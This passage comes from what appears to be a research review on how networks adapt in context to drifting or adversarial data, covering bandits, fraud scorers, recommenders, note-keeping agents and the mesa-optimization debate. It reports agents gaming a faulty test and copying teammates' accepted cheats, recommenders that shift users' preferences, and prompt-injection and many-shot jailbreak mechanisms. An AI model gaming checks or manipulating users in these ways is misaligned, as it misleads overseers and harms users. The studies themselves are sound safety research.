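The defence worked best on bandits with ten arms whose payoffs all depended on the same two hidden numbers. Under attack, the defended transformer's regret was 2.5, compared with 35.2 for LinUCB, 35.4 for a robust version of LinUCB, and 71.4 for the undefended transformer. On clean data, all four had a regret between 2.9 and 3.9. When the arms are related, a corrupted payoff for one arm conflicts with the evidence from the others, which makes it easier to detect. But the undefended transformer had trained on the same kind of bandit and still did worst under attack, so learning the structure of the tasks was not enough without training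 on corrupted data.

The team also used a small version of the Dark Room grid with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. Attacks cut the undefended transformer's average reward from 306.8 to 143.5. The defended transformer earned 242.2 under attack and 267.4 on clean data, so the defence reduced reward on clean data more here than on bandits. Natural policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, earned 228.9 under attack, but only after 100 episodes of practice on each task. In a 3D world seen through a camera, the defended transformer earned 104.8 under attack, against 83.5 for another standard method with the same amount of practice.

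In all these experiments, an oracle supplied the best action as the training label. When the researchers replaced 30% of these labels with the second-best arm, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 on clean data. A developer who trains on records of real use, rather than on simulated bandits, often doesn't know the best arm. Lee and colleagues had shown that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can supply the labels instead, but that may fail if an attacker also corrupts the rewards this agent learns from.

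### Training on regret

Another line of work needs no labels and aims at the worst case over all sequences of data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) began *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* by testing the language models of the time on repeated choices. After each choice, the model saw the loss of every option. This setting is called full information and is easier than a bandit problem.

GPT-4 did well on many sequences, including some with a simple alternating pattern, but failed on two that the researchers designed. In one, the better option still alternated, but the losses had some noise. In the other, an adversary looked at the model's probabilities for two options and gave a loss of 10 to the more probable one and 0 to the other.

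The adaptive sequence is hard because confidence leads to high regret, even when past data seem to justify it. The two losses add up to 10 in every round, so over T rounds one of the options has a total loss of at most 5T. A player who puts 90% on one option in every round loses 9 per round on average and so has a regret of at least 4T. A player who stays close to 50% on each option loses about 5 per round and has almost no regret.

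Park and colleagues then trained small transformers with regret as the training loss. The program draws a sequence of losses, lets the network choose in every round, and computes how much more the network lost than the best fixed option would have. This calculation needs only the sequence and the network's choices, so no one has to label the right choices. Ideally, training would minimise regret on the worst possible sequence, but that is hard to compute, so the researchers draw a batch of sequences and give more weight to those with high regret. As the batch size and the extra weight grow without limit, the weighted regret approaches the worst case. They proved that in this limit, with enough training data, a network that minimises the training loss has close to the lowest worst-case regret its architecture allows.

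Their more concrete theorem concerns a single layer of linear attention and batches of one sequence, where no sequence gets extra weight. The layer's best possible weights, with a final step that keeps the output within bounds, implement follow-the-regularized-leader. This classical method favours options that have done well so far, but limits how far it moves towards them. In experiments, regret-trained transformers handled both sequences on which GPT-4 had failed, but GPT-4 had lower regret in repeated games.

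In that theorem the policy is a point inside a ball. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, took up the more natural case in which the network outputs a probability for each option. They studied the rule

πₜ = softmax(−k Σ ℓₛ)

where ℓₛ lists the losses of all options in round s, the sum covers the rounds before t, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. If two options have total losses of 3 and 5 and k is 0.5, the better one gets a probability of 73%. The rule is called smoothed fictitious play. With k of the order of 1/√T, it has a worst-case guarantee like the √T bound in the section on theory.

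The training losses in this proof are random noise with mean zero. Each loss is independent of past losses, so every policy has an expected loss of zero and the same average regret. The proof works because training minimises the squared regret, which penalises large regrets most. Large regrets tend to occur on sequences where one option happened to do very well, and a network can reduce them by favouring whichever option has done best so far.

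Park and Ozdaglar proved that smoothed fictitious play, with k of about this size, is a stationary point of the training loss for one layer of linear attention. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent would stay at that point, but it might not reach it, and better weights might exist. In an experiment with three options and 20 rounds, training came close to this rule: from three random starts, it produced policies that differed from the rule by less than 3% of the probability on average. Transformers with two and four layers, which the theorem doesn't cover, also learned to favour the better option. Their regret after 20 rounds was about 4.4 and 4.3, compared with 7.0 for equal probabilities.

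Training never included an opponent, so the guarantee comes from the rule that the weights implement. A larger network, which can fit its training sequences more closely, may not learn a rule with the same guarantee.

A worst-case regret bound also assumes that the learner sees its true losses, even when an opponent chooses them. Let C be the total, over all rounds, of the largest change an attacker makes to any option's loss in that round. The learner's true loss can exceed its observed loss by up to C, and the best option's true loss can be lower than its observed loss by up to C, so the true regret can exceed the observed regret by up to 2C. If the attacker corrupts 200 of 500 rounds and changes losses by up to 1 in each, 2C can reach 400. When losses lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 500 anyway, so the bound is of little use.

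### Swap regret

The regret discussed so far is external regret, which compares the learner with the best single option in hindsight. It can be zero although the learner keeps making the same avoidable mistake. Suppose a player chooses A in 50 rounds and B in another 50, with these losses per round:

| | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 rounds in which the player chose A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
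| The 50 rounds in which the player chose B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The player's total loss is 50. It would have lost 75 by always choosing A or always choosing B, and 50 by always choosing C, so its external regret is zero. But if it had chosen C every time it chose A, and B as before, it would have lost only 25. Swap regret allows one such replacement for each option, and here it is 25.

The difference between external and swap regret matters when several learners play against one another. If every player's average external regret tends to zero, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. If every player's average swap regret tends to zero, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its action even after learning which one it was about to play.

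A classical method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour achieves low swap regret by running one ordinary learner for each option. The learner for option A decides what to play in place of A, and its feedback counts in proportion to how often the player chooses A. The method then finds probabilities for the options that stay the same after these replacements. Park and Ozdaglar built this method into a network with one attention head for each option and a last layer that finds the stable probabilities. They proved that the Blum–Mansour method is a stationary point of a squared swap-regret loss.

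The researchers tested trained networks on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. After 20 rounds, the most a network could have gained by replacing one action with another was 0.063 per round, compared with 0.062 for the classical method and 0.111 for playing every action with equal probability. The network's figure was 0.097 without rescaling its weights by a factor fixed in advance. The proofs assume full information, a single layer and training data made of noise, and they don't show that training converges. They also don't cover a bandit player, who sees only one payoff per round, when some of those payoffs are false.

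### Opponents who shape the learner

An opponent can also steer an in-context learner without falsifying anything. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

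The team first trained an agent with memory against randomly drawn fixed strategies. The agent learned to work out its opponent's strategy within an episode and play the best response. The team then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the frozen agent, using its own choices to lead it to cooperate on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward. Every payoff the frozen agent saw was genuine. It could be extorted because it adapted to its opponent, whereas an agent that always defected could not have been led to cooperate.

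When two extorting agents played each other and both continued to train, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents also came to cooperate when the team trained them from scratch with half of their episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, without revealing which was which. They ended in mutual defection if they trained only against other learners, or if the team identified the opponent at the start of each episode. Cooperation in this experiment therefore required agents to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves.

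Weis and colleagues see this as a scalable route to cooperation between AI agents. Their evidence comes from small networks in one two-player game, and the players cooperated only when both players' weights kept changing. A deployed agent with frozen weights, facing people who keep learning about it, is more like the agent that was extorted.

Poker researchers try to limit this exposure. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. It ignores how the opponent has played, so it can't be misled, but it also earns less than it could against weak players. *StratFormer* (2026) presents a transformer that starts from equilibrium play and learns to depart from it, further against weak opponents than against strong ones. In Leduc Hold'em, a much simplified form of poker, it gained against most of the six opponent types and stayed close to equilibrium results against an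 equilibrium player. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that trains against a league of its own earlier versions and reads the history of previous hands. It won considerably more from flawed hand-designed players while remaining competitive with equilibrium strategies. A harder test for either agent would be an opponent that deliberately plays badly for some hands and then changes strategy.

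### Adaptation and prompt injection

Language models also learn from the text in their context, some of which comes from unknown sources. Genewein and colleagues suggested that this learning and susceptibility to prompt injection share a mechanism, and they expect both in a model that infers when the source of its data has changed. An injected instruction would then act like the false tails in the switching-coin example. They offered this as a conjecture, and their experiments used only streams of zeros and ones, with no attacker.

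The best support comes from a related attack, in which a prompt contains many examples of bad behaviour and the model continues the pattern. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues modelled this as Bayesian updating in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). The log odds that a model shows a behaviour are its prior log odds plus the evidence from the examples, and this evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. The behaviour hardly changes at first, then shifts quickly once the evidence outweighs the prior, much like the fixed-coin learner's forecast after ten heads. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations changes the prior, and so changes how many examples the shift takes.

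The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used for fitting. It covered both harmful personas and harmless ones that models normally avoid, as one would expect if the two shared a mechanism. But the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several mechanisms could produce behaviour that fits the same formula. Prompt injection also usually relies on one instruction instead of many examples. In a Bayesian account, one instruction can count as very strong evidence of a switch, but this flexibility makes the account harder to refute.

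Other results suggest that a model can learn to discount bad examples and still learn from useful ones. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to resist bad examples. The model became much less susceptible to them, and each further bad example had less influence, but it could still learn a harmless task from examples. Similarly, the bandit player trained against attackers discounted false rewards and still found the best arm.

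A rival explanation comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label, so injected text can pass for a trusted source. If this is right, the main failure is misidentifying the source, and even a model that learned slowly from context could still obey the wrong person. Both explanations could be partly right, since a Bayesian reader also has to infer where a text comes from.

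*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that training models to ignore irrelevant context made prompt injection less successful in five models on three benchmarks. If learning from context and susceptibility to prompt injection share a mechanism, this training should also make models slower to learn harmless tasks from context, unless it teaches them to distinguish trusted from untrusted text. Measuring both learning and susceptibility throughout training, with the source of the text held constant, would distinguish these possibilities.

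Researchers could also intervene inside the network, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains. They could find the circuits that a language model needs to learn a harmless task from context, disable them, and measure how often injected instructions still work. If injections failed only as often as they do after equal damage elsewhere in the network, the conjecture would be much less plausible. If they failed far more often, while the model still followed its real user's instructions, that would be strong evidence for a shared mechanism.

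## Services trained on changing data

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks, decided when to reset the memory, and usually trained the network on the kinds of change it would later face. Companies seldom build services this way. They collect records, fit a model to them, and refit it once the data have drifted. Whether this produces an in-context learner depends on what the model keeps in memory and how the company arranges its training data.

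### Four conditions

The theory and the small experiments suggest four conditions under which training on changing data should produce a network that adapts to change:

1. Memory. The service carries information from earlier inputs to later ones.
2. Span. Single training sequences run across changes, so evidence about an old rule and evidence about its replacement appear together.
3. Payoff. Adapting within a sequence lowers the training loss. The history must reveal something about the current rule that the current input and the weights don't, and early enough to be useful.
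4. Variety. The changes differ enough that the network can't simply store a response to each one. How many it takes depends on the network's size and the length of training, as the diversity experiments showed.

A service that meets all four conditions may still fail to adapt, because training may not find the best solution. If only variety is missing, the service may still recognise a familiar change and switch to a stored response.

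Run and Ding propose auditing training data for span and payoff by asking whether it contains cases in which previously useful context becomes invalid, and whether training rewards the model for changing its behaviour when that happens. They want developers to ask this about individual context windows. A data set can contain thousands of tasks even if every window in it is internally consistent. Training on such data teaches a model to work out a rule but not to abandon one.

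The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of service.

| Condition | Fraud scorer that sees one transaction at a time | Recommender that reads a long user history | Language-model agent that saves notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Span | No | Yes, if the histories are long enough | Seldom, for its own notes |
| Payoff | No | Probably | Depends on its training |
| Variety | Yes, but useless without memory | Yes across users, less for events that affect everyone | Yes for text in general, unclear for outdated notes |

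### A fraud scorer retrained every night

Stripe's *How we built it* describes Radar, a system that assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of an online payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds whether to allow it. In 2021 Stripe advertised that it could retrain Radar's models every day, and a press release on Finextra, *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, describes the training as nightly.

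Suppose first that a scorer like this takes only the current payment as input. Payments with a certain feature are fraudulent 80% of the time in some weeks and 20% in others. If the scorer is trained on all weeks together, its best prediction is 50%, with a log loss of 0.69. If the company retrains it on this week's payments, it predicts 80% and its loss falls to 0.50. If thieves then change their methods and the rate drops to 20%, it still predicts 80%, and its loss is 1.33 until the next retraining.

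The engineers' training program adapts this service to drift by updating the network's weights. Because the network has no memory, each payment is in effect an episode of length one, so training does not favour a network that learns from its inputs, however much the data drift.

Adding memory doesn't necessarily change this, even if the scorer can also read the last hundred payments and their outcomes. If it trains on years of data, it can use this history to infer which kind of week it is, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to nearly 0.50. But if it trains only on the latest week, the rate is 80% throughout, so the weights can store that number and the history doesn't improve predictions. Frequent retraining on recent data can therefore remove the pressure to learn from the history.

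Real scorers usually have more history than this. Radar's inputs include the number of cards previously used from an internet address, so a database serves as a memory, and the engineers chose what it holds. They once added an input showing whether a business was under a distributed fraud attack, but it helped less than they had expected. Stripe explains that the model was already picking up these patterns. If so, the frozen scorer treats some payments differently during an attack. This is an inference from the new input's limited benefit, since the article reports no test in which engineers held a payment fixed and varied the history.

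Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, compared a frozen model with and without history. They replayed nine weeks of transactions from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in their original order. Their baseline was CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, which they trained once and did not update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 21.6 percentage points less of the fraud than CatBoost when it read only the current transaction, and 5.0 points more when it could also read up to 15 of the user's earlier transactions and a summary of their timing and amounts.

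In the eighth week, thieves made 206 small fraudulent transactions in a coordinated burst. A periodically retrained CatBoost caught 9.2 percentage points more of them than the static version, while the frozen language model with history caught 38.4 points more. In this replay, outcomes became available only after two weekly cycles, so retraining could not have used outcomes from the burst.

Tan and colleagues measured how history affected a frozen model's decisions and found a large effect under drift. But the model had no labelled examples of the new attack, so it probably didn't learn a new rule. The result would make sense if the weights already encoded what a suspicious run of payments generally looks like. The same model's detection rate was 16.4 percentage points lower than static CatBoost's on a set of 55 high-value frauds.

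A service can also adapt between retrainings by following a rule that people wrote. *FraudFox* (2026) describes such a system, which runs inside a live fraud-prevention service. In a synthetic test, a good detector and a useless one swapped quality at step 30. The version of FraudFox that gave older data exponentially less weight recovered faster than the one without forgetting. An operator who sees a service recover from a shift therefore can't conclude that its network has learned to learn.

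### Networks built for drifting tables

Some researchers set out to meet the four conditions on purpose. TabPFN is a transformer that reads a table of labelled rows as its context and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights. It trains on synthetic tables. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, made those tables drift:

1. Generate a random network of causes, in which each variable depends on others through weighted links, plus noise.
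2. Divide the table into time periods, and feed the number of each period into a second random network. Its outputs change a few of the links in the first.
3. Draw rows for each period, and choose some variables as inputs and one as the label.
4. Train the transformer to predict the labels of later rows from the earlier ones.

The model trained on about 30.7 million such tables. On eight synthetic test tables, its accuracy in later periods was 0.754, compared with 0.665 for the strongest alternative. On ten real tables, the gain was smaller, from 0.712 to 0.736, and a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases rose only from 0.820 to 0.822. Helli and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the drifting training tables, because their method of encoding time contributed little.

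This is measured adaptation in context, but it is easier than recovering from a surprise. The model receives each period's number as an input and extrapolates a trend from labelled rows, without seeing any labels from the later periods. It may not need training on drift to do this well. *NOMADD* (2026) fits an ordinary model to each period and extrapolates the series of fits into the future. Applied to a pretrained tabular model, its results on real data sets were statistically indistinguishable from those of the best method pretrained to handle drift.

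In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested frozen tabular models under conditions closer to those of a running service. The models received nine streams of data, one row at a time. After each prediction, the true label arrived and the labelled row replaced the oldest one in the model's context. The best frozen model, TabFM, had an average accuracy of 86.9% across the streams, and the much smaller TabICL reached 86.0%. The best conventional method, which kept updating its parameters, reached 81.0%.

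In one experiment, they isolated the role of the context by keeping TabICL's weights fixed and changing only how often new rows entered its memory. The table shows TabICL's accuracy.

| Stream | New context every row | Every 100 rows | Every 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity meters | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.710 |
| Weather | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| Synthetic, abrupt changes | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.917 |
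| Synthetic, recurring changes | 0.767 | 0.764 | 0.737 |

On the meter stream, where the task is to tell which household a day's readings came from, outdated context lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. Part of that drop may not be due to a changing rule, because recent rows also help when neighbouring labels tend to be alike. On the synthetic stream, the rule does change, abruptly and three times. The frozen models recovered from the first change faster than most conventional methods, three of which did not regain even the lowest accuracy level in the comparison before the next change.

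The forgetting in this set-up comes from the memory, which drops its oldest row at every step. A network that has learned only to fit the rows it is given will follow a drifting stream if newer rows keep replacing older ones. This would explain why TabICL, which had no special training for drift, did better than Drift-Resilient TabPFN (83.8%). Training on drift still helped, all else being equal, since plain TabPFN, with the same size and architecture as the drift-resilient version, reached only 80.5%.

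More elaborate memories made little difference. *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) introduced a memory split into a short-term buffer and a long-term store with balanced classes. CURE, introduced by Lee, Choi and colleagues in *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (2026), keeps recent and uncertain examples and removes redundant ones. Verma and colleagues replaced each with a plain buffer of the latest rows and found almost no change in accuracy. CURE's selection helped when labels arrived late, but only on the meter stream. The size of the buffer mattered more, though a larger buffer didn't always improve accuracy. On the stream with abrupt changes, TabICL did slightly better with 500 rows than with 1,000.

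Labels usually arrive late in fraud detection, which limits any learner that adapts through labelled examples. Such learners can also be too slow. TabFM took 167 milliseconds per row on average, longer than Stripe allows for a whole decision, while a standard ensemble of decision trees took about 6 milliseconds. Applications are nevertheless spreading. *StreamTab* (2026) uses a frozen tabular model to predict which pairs in a network will interact next, and updates the model's context as new interactions arrive.

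### Recommenders and the people who use them

Of the three services, a recommender that predicts a user's next click from the last thousand is the most likely to become an in-context learner through ordinary training. Each user is a task, and each history is a sequence in which tastes change without notice. For example, someone who has finished planning a wedding no longer wants to see wedding cakes. To predict clicks after such a change, the network has to discount older clicks, and millions of users produce too many changes for it to memorize each one in its weights.

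The conditions hold less well for events that affect everyone. An election appears in millions of histories, but it is a single event, and the next retraining can store the right response to it. The conditions also hold less well for a recommender that reads only the last twenty clicks, because few changes of any kind would fall within one window.

For deployed systems, this argument is an inference from their design. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes a transformer used in production to predict credit defaults from customers' transaction histories. Its developers monitor usage patterns for drift, which can show that customers have changed but doesn't measure how the model responds.

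In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a network in simulation to estimate a user's current preferences from the items a recommender had offered and the ones the user had chosen. The network anticipated changes in preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules of the simulation.

Part of the change in such data comes from the recommender itself, because what people see affects what they later want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. The second method may raise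 the score even though nobody intended it.

Krueger and colleagues built small "unit tests" to see which training methods produce models that influence their own future data. In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent trained only on its current reward should therefore defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions, which in this test stands for influencing the data.

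Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperated benefited from their own earlier moves, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. In large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though each still trained only on its current reward.

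This outer loop is a form of meta-learning, but the agents did not learn in memory. Each agent was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, and it received no record of earlier rounds. Selection among weights produced the change, so the study is not evidence that in-context learners try to influence their users. Even without an outer loop, a standard algorithm called Q-learning, again trained only on the current reward, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

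Training could still give an in-context learner the incentive. If the reward is the total over a long episode, training directly reinforces early actions that make later inputs more favourable. It doesn't reinforce such actions in a network that only predicts recorded clicks, since the network's outputs can't alter the recording. But a company might try several versions on live users and keep the one with the most engagement after a month, which could have the same effect as population-based training.

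Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that improves its environment then leaves the benefit to another learner. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without the outer loop, except in some small populations with frequent selection.

The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service. Showing a user an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender was a one-layer network, again without memory. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers built these influences on users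 into the simulation, so the results show that an outer loop can amplify them but not how strong they are in real services.

A recommender can influence users' preferences even when it has no incentive to do so. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, whose objective was only to satisfy users' current tastes, did the same to a lesser degree. Both based their recommendations on what users had previously been offered and chosen.

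A fraud scorer changes its own data by blocking payments, because nobody finds out whether a blocked payment was legitimate. Its later training data and its users' histories therefore contain outcomes only for payments it allowed. If it wrongly suspects some kind of payment, it can keep doing so because no outcome contradicts it.

### Agents that keep notes

A language model that saves notes between sessions has memory, and training on varied text has enabled it to learn from context. It is less likely to have trained on long sequences in which its own notes went out of date. Even agents meta-trained on repeated attempts usually faced the same task each time. Such a model should pick up information from its notes easily but be worse at recognising when they no longer apply.

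Tan and colleagues tested a written memory of this sort. Each week a language model summarised its past outcomes in free text, then read the summary when making later decisions. The share of transactions blocked rose from 6.0% to 14.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 8.6% to 41.4% for GPT-5.4, though only about 5% of the transactions were fraudulent. The models caught more fraud but also blocked many more honest customers. The researchers recommend a system in which the language model only proposes rules, and an ordinary program accepts those that past outcomes support. With Sonnet 4.6, this system blocked 6.1% of transactions and still caught more fraud than the same model without the rules.

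When several agents share a record, one agent's behaviour can spread to the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated.

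Agents in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled with whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights were the same throughout, and in the controlled experiments Vaid varied only the record, so those experiments directly measured the effect of context on behaviour.

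It is less certain what the agents learned from the record. They saw a method that worked and a label suggesting that it was allowed, and both seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when it was labelled "rejected", but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

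Vaid tested whether the habit lasts, which is the important question for persistent memory. Some agents got a second problem with an empty record, in the same conversation as the first. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap that could easily be chance with 168 agents in each group. In this experiment, the habit carried over mainly when the agent kept the full conversation. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat in a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects.

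Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second of the two problems, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Tests for a drifting service

A service's average score may not show how it responds to change. Run and Ding recommend several measures for operators to read together, three of which suit services with drifting data.

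Recovery time is the number of steps after a change until average performance over a short window reaches a chosen fraction, such as 90%, of the best possible.

Sensitivity to stale context compares the same frozen model with and without outdated material in its memory:

S = J(valid history) − J(valid history + outdated history)

Here J is the average performance. If S is large, old evidence is misleading the model. In a version of this test in Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied a cheat when the record showed that it had been accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat.

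Dynamic regret, the version of regret with a moving benchmark, is here

D = Σₜ (Vₜ* − Vₜ)

where Vₜ* is the value achieved by the best policy for the conditions at time t, and Vₜ is the service's own.

Suppose the best possible scorer catches 90% of fraud every week. After thieves change their methods, service A catches 60% for ten weeks, while service B catches 30% for five weeks and then 90% for the next five. Over the ten weeks, both average 60% and have a total dynamic regret of 300 percentage points. But B recovers after five weeks, while A never does. A is the better choice if thieves change their methods every month, and B is better if they change them once a year.

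To test whether the network itself adapts, an operator has to freeze its weights, because otherwise nightly retraining may explain any recovery after the data changes. Erasing the network's memory, as in the robot-hand trials, then shows how much the memory contributes to that recovery. Any forgetting rule outside the network, such as a buffer that drops old rows, needs a separate comparison.

Run and Ding also want every memory tested on two opposite cases, one where it should discard old context and one where an old rule returns. A service can pass the first by keeping only recent data and the second by keeping everything. In Verma and colleagues' recurring stream, for instance, the rule changed every 5,000 rows and later came back. By then, a buffer of 1,000 rows had lost every example from the rule's last appearance, so the model had to start again each time.

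Dynamic regret is the hardest of the three to measure because nobody knows the best policy for a live service. An operator can estimate that policy afterwards by training a model on data from after the change. Recorded data also leave out how people would have reacted to different decisions. In Tan and colleagues' replay, transactions that their system would have blocked still appeared in users' later histories, and thieves could not respond to its choices. A trial on a small share of live traffic would capture some of those reactions, though thieves may behave differently once the system handles every payment.

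## The dispute over learned optimizers and hidden goals

Recovery time and dynamic regret measure how well a service adapts to change. Neither would reveal a different problem that worries some AI safety researchers. A network that has learned to adapt may also have acquired an objective of its own, which its developers did not choose and can't see in its scores. Applied to services, the argument has four steps:

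1. Training on varied tasks produces a network that learns in its activations.
2. A network that learns in this way is an optimizer, with an objective represented inside it.
3. That objective can differ from the training objective and still lead to high scores in training.
4. Giving the system a narrow job prevents none of this.

The experiments in earlier sections support the first step, provided that the network has memory and its training data meet the other conditions for adaptation, but the remaining steps are disputed.

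### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard form of the argument. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A chess program that compares lines of play meets this definition. Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

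Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the network it finds also searches for good outputs, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". Its mesa-objective is whatever it uses to rank its options. Developers write the training objective, but gradient descent selects networks by their outputs, so a trained network can have any mesa-objective that produced good outputs during training. Making the mesa-objective agree with the training objective is the inner alignment problem, which is separate from the outer alignment problem of making the training objective agree with what the developers want.

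Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour mesa-optimizers, and they give a toy model of why. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidate policies. Training supplies P bits in total. Producing a network that can do x bits of optimization on each task costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over N kinds of task. Each kind of task then receives

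(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x², a function chosen only for illustration. With two kinds of task, the best x is 1, and the network contributes 1 of the 50.5 bits that each task receives. With ten kinds, the best x is 5, and the network contributes 5 of 12.5 bits. With twenty, it contributes all the bits. As the number of kinds grows, training gains more by building a good searcher than by tuning a response to each task.

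The model assumes that every kind of task needs a completely different policy, and bandits often violate that assumption. Wang and colleagues trained on 20,000 bandits, but when the two arms always have opposite payoff probabilities, one short rule plays every such bandit optimally. In the model, N is then 1, however many bandits the training program draws. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague and that the model makes questionable assumptions. Their better examples are chess and Go, where positions branch so much that the best programs of the time searched explicitly through moves.

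Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours stored rules of thumb over search. Giving a network memory favours search, because the network can save intermediate results and continue a computation at the next step.

Elsewhere in the same work, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues write that meta-learning seems closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other existing machine learning research, and name the two bandit papers of 2016. This is weaker than claiming that the bandit players were mesa-optimizers. In 2019 they expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems, and thought it would be hard to recognise without better tools for examining networks and a precise definition of optimization.

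### The argument over the bandit results

In 2020, AI safety researchers argued online about whether the bandit players were already mesa-optimizers. The argument began when one participant summarized the 2018 paper on the prefrontal cortex and said they considered the work a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends to produce it. Nobody had programmed the second learning procedure, and the conditions for it seemed ordinary: a network with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a series of similar tasks.

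Critics replied that the result followed from basic theory. In a bandit task, the agent isn't told which arm is better, so the best policy has to depend on past pulls and payoffs. Reinforcement learning often finds good policies, so they thought it unsurprising that it found one that explores first and then keeps to the better arm. The critics accepted that learning took place in the activations, but they denied that this was evidence of internal search, since the experiments had mostly recorded behaviour.

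The bandits with opposite arms show why behaviour can't establish whether a learner contains an optimizer. One way to play them is with a counter that starts at zero. It goes up by 1 after a win on the left or a loss on the right and down by 1 after the opposite results, and the player pulls left when it is positive and right when it is negative. Another way is to estimate each arm's payoff from the whole record and pick the arm with the higher estimate, which is a very small search with an explicit objective. If the two methods break ties in the same way, they make the same choice after every possible record. They also make the same mistakes when the arms are unrelated, provided that the search still assumes opposite arms.

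Defenders of the original reading pointed to the more complex tasks. RL² found targets in mazes it had never seen, and one participant found it hard to imagine how it could do this without something like a search for the exit. But a network can explore a maze by following rules such as avoiding corridors it has just left, and the agent sometimes searched again for a target it had already found. Defenders also cited the two-step task, in which the network's choices looked like planning, though Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that the network was using a stored rule.

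Networks range from those that only recognise which familiar task they face to those that can work out a task unlike any in training. A more lasting point from the debate, which doesn't depend on search, is that the closer a network is to the second kind, the less its training data constrain its behaviour. Such a network could competently do something unwanted in a new situation. This led one participant to expect misaligned objectives more often, though they conceded that the bandit results themselves were only slight evidence. The experiments on task diversity have since shown that networks do become more general in this sense. But the general solutions found in these experiments, such as ridge regression, are methods of prediction, so they are poor evidence about goals.

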